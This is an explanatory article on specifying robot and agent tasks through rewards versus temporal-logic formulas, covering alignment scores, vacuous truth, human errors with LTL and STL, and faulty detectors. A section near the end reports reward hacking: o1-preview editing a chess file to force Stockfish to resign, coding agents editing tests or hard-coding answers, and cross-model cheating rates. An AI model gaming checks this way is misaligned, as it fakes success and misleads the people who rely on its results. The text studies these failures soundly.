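A designer can look for errors by comparing the reward with a person's judgements of example runs. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose a score called the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person says which of two runs, or two mixtures of runs, is better, and a program checks whether their returns rank them the same way. If there are no ties, the score is the number of agreements minus disagreements, divided by the number of pairs, so eight agreements in ten pairs give 0.6. Adding a potential-based shaping reward doesn't change the score if all the runs start in the same way and never end.

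In their driving example, a safe trip has a return of 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. A car that crashes on 10% of trips then has an average return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, which is higher than the return for staying parked. Most people would prefer the parked car, so the designer can find this error without training an agent. Parking would score higher only if the return for a crash were below −90.

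In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) tested the score on 11 practitioners, who set the eight weights in the reward for a simulated lunar lander. Everyone saw the return of each run and an expert's preferences between pairs of runs, and six people also saw the score. Agents trained on those six people's rewards landed on the pad in 63% of attempts, compared with 20% for the other five. The standard errors were 18 and 20 percentage points, so the size of the gain is uncertain. The work was also slow, with people changing their weights an average of 44 times with the score and 50 times without it.

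Language models can now do much of this work. The model writes reward code, a program trains an agent on it, and the model revises the code based on the results. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares six such methods and finds that a high benchmark score does not ensure the intended behaviour. On walking and crawling tasks for a simulated humanoid, 9 of 67 trained policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reward, but two of the researchers rated all nine movements unnatural. Hand-written programs that hopped backwards or rocked in place scored about as well, and the backward hopping shows that the benchmark's reward is faulty regardless of the researchers' ratings. On another task, a robot that scored well at scratching a patient's itch pressed on the arm with over 3,000 newtons of force, enough to cause severe pain.

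### A formula that holds because nothing happens

The equivalent error in a formula often involves the word "if". Suppose the warehouse has a counter with a button that customers press to request a box. The designer writes "always, if there is a request, it is eventually served", or G(request → F served). Each run lasts one day, customers press the button ten times a day if they can reach it, and the robot serves each request with probability 0.99.

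| Policy | Requests | Average number served | Probability that the formula is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serve every request | 10 | 9.9 | 0.90 |
| Park in front of the button | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Serve one request, then park in front of the button | 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

A formula requiring the agent to eventually respond if someone presses a request button is also true when nobody presses it, which logicians call vacuous truth. The formula's automaton has one state for "nothing owed" and another for "request waiting", and it accepts a run that keeps returning to "nothing owed". If the agent blocks the button, the automaton never leaves that state, so blocking the button is the policy most likely to satisfy the formula.

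The designer could add "and there is eventually a request". The third policy then becomes the best, because it serves one customer and shuts out the other nine. Adding "never park in front of the button" prevents this, but the robot could still block the aisle that leads to the counter. The most reliable fix is to take the condition out of the robot's control, for example by having customers send requests by phone.

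A reward can have the same flaw. With a penalty of 1 for each unserved request, blocking the button earns 0 and serving customers earns −0.1 on average. A reward of 1 for each served request avoids this, since serving earns 9.9 and blocking earns 0. But if the robot can press the button itself, it can earn more by requesting boxes that nobody wants.

The designer can detect the problem by counting how many successful runs include a request. If few do, the formula's success rate is weak evidence of how well the robot serves requests. It is harder to think of such a check for every condition in a long formula.

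### Writing and reading formulas

Some errors come from misunderstanding the logic itself. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues began the study in *Little Tricky Logic* (2022) after two of them attended a talk where a roboticist explained LTL incorrectly and nobody in the audience noticed. They collected mistakes from a class of 90 students and used them to write questions for three more groups. The table shows the share of wrong answers.

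| Group | Writing a formula from English | Explaining a formula in English |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students in a logic course | 47% | 23% |
| 29 researchers who had used LTL | 28% | 15% |
| 11 students from a later course | 47% | 24% |

The most common mistake in writing formulas was to leave out "always". If a robot must go to its charger whenever its battery is low, and the charger is one step away, the right formula is "always, if the battery is low, then next at the charger". Without "always", the formula applies only to the first step, so a robot that starts with a full battery satisfies it whatever happens later.

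Many students also wrongly believed that "p until q" can be true if q never happens. A designer who makes this mistake may require a visit that was meant to be optional.

Ambiguous English can also cause errors. Greenman and colleagues asked for a formula meaning "Blue will turn on", intending that a blue light should be on now or later. Some students reasonably wrote that it must be off now and on later. A language model that translates plain requests into formulas also has to choose between such readings. If it chooses wrongly, the formula may still be well formed, and the user has to notice that it means something else.

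In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested whether people can notice such errors. They showed 62 people a game of capture the flag on a grid and a specification in signal temporal logic, and asked them whether every plan that satisfied the specification would win the game. Participants chose the right answer out of three 45% of the time, compared with about 33% for guessing.

Participants did well when the specification was correct and badly when it allowed a losing plan. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may stop looking once they find one winning plan. Translating the symbols into English did not significantly improve accuracy. People who knew formal methods did somewhat better, but they were as confident when wrong as when right. Few participants had practice at this kind of checking, so trained inspectors might do better. In *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues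 (2024) tried using active learning to help people check specifications.

### When detectors are wrong

A correct formula can still fail if the program that detects its propositions is faulty. Suppose the detector for "in O" gives a false alarm on 1% of steps. The first false alarm moves the automaton to "failed" for the rest of the run. Under a reward function, a false alarm would add one penalty, but the robot could still earn the reward for delivery.

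False alarms can also change which policy is best. For the short route past O (ten steps) and the long, safe one (twenty steps), the success rates according to the detector are:

- Short route: 0.95 × 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.86
- Long route: 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82

The agent learns the short route, which enters O in one run out of twenty.

The designer could make the automaton require two alarms in a row before ending a run. If the errors are independent, false alarms then end only about 0.2% of runs on the long route. But the automaton would also miss a robot that really clips the corner of O for a single step.

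Errors that always occur in the same place are more dangerous, because the agent can learn to use them. Suppose a shiny patch of floor makes the detector report "at A" on 30% of steps. A robot that waits there for ten steps gets at least one such report with probability 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. If it then drives to B without a box, the automaton still moves to "done". If the real route to A works only 90% of the time, the robot does better by waiting on the patch.

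When a detector is unreliable, a program can keep a probability for each state of the reward machine, but it has to model how the detector's errors at successive steps are related. Otherwise, a robot can raise its estimated progress by standing still. Suppose a camera image suggests a 30% chance that the robot is at A. If the robot doesn't move and the program treats ten such images as independent chances to visit A, it will calculate a 97% probability that the robot has been there. The probability should stay at 30%, because the robot was either at A for all ten images or for none of them.

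Judging success from video has similar problems. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, people's ratings of whether a robot had completed its task correlated well with the benchmark score when a robot arm moved objects (0.78), but poorly for tasks that involved caring for a patient (0.36) or controlling a humanoid (0.26), where success depends on forces and speeds that are hard to see. A language model also scored clips in which the camera angle hid the result, and the researchers discovered this only by watching the clips.

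### Language models and exact checks

Developers also train and test language models against exact checks, such as whether a program passes its unit tests. Like a formula, each check has only two possible results, pass or fail. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model passes the check, or raises its score, without doing the task.

In February 2025, TIME reported an experiment in which the research group Palisade told language models to win at chess against Stockfish, a program far stronger than any of them. While losing one game, OpenAI's o1-preview wrote in its notes that the task was to win, "not necessarily to win fairly in a chess game". It then edited the file that stored the positions of the pieces, and Stockfish resigned. This satisfied the instruction to win, even though the model had not won by playing chess.

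Coding agents can cheat by writing the expected answers into their programs or by editing the tests. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) found in *EvilGenie* that adding hidden tests hardly improved the detection of such cheating, while a language model judge was highly effective in clear cases.

Rates of cheating vary widely between models. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan (2026) launched a public tracker with a reward hacking test. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives rates over 25 scenarios of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7, and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The rates also depend on the scenarios. Opus 5.5 had the lowest rate on CheatBench, a benchmark from the Center for AI Safety, but that rate was 11%, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety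 org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'*.

### Are formulas easier to inspect, test and correct?

Supporters of formal specification often claim that people can understand formulas more easily than other descriptions of behaviour. Siu and colleagues found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that made such claims about temporal logic. Three cited research on human understanding, and none had tested the claim on people other than the authors. Siu and colleagues' own experiment counts against the claim, but it doesn't show that rewards are easier to inspect, because the participants saw no rewards. Booth and colleagues' participants wrote rewards for a different game, so the two studies can't be compared directly.

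The case for testing is stronger. A formula accepts or rejects any single run, so a designer can write down a run, decide whether it should count as a success and compare that decision with the formula's result. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) describes a program that starts with up to millions of candidate formulas and asks the user to label runs, so the user never has to read a formula. After each answer, the program discards every formula that classifies the run differently. In the warehouse, the program might show a run in which the robot goes to B, then to A, then back to B. If the user accepts the run, the program can discard every formula that forbids an early visit to B.

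But rewards can be tested on example runs too, as the alignment score shows. One run can reveal an error in a formula, whereas a return means little until the designer compares it with another return. Both tests cover only runs that someone thought of. A designer who never imagined a robot blocking the button would not test for it, and a trained agent might find that policy first. Tools that generate example runs can help. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) translated a standard for automated driving into formulas, using a debugger that produces example runs for a formula. It reports that the debugger was useful even to people with a background in logic, although it did not include a controlled study.

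Formulas also have a provable advantage when a designer corrects them. Adding a requirement with "and" cannot make a previously unacceptable run count as a success, because every run that satisfies the new formula also satisfies the old one. Changing one weight in a reward, by contrast, can alter the ranking of runs that have nothing to do with the error. The advantage is limited to the definition of success, and the agent may still learn an entirely different policy from the new formula. It also doesn't apply when the designer has to relax a formula that was too strict.

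Some evidence suggests that corrections can be quick. *CEDAR* (2026) describes learning automata for instructions in the game Minecraft from counterexamples, which are runs that the current automaton misclassifies. "Sleep at night" required eight counterexamples, "mining only at night" five and "stay in windswept forest" four. These counts can't be fairly compared with the 44 changes to the lunar lander's reward, because the tasks were too different. One of the CEDAR researchers supplied all the counterexamples, so the experiment doesn't show how well other people would do. A wrong counterexample can also teach the program the wrong specification, and the automaton will still match every answer the user gave.
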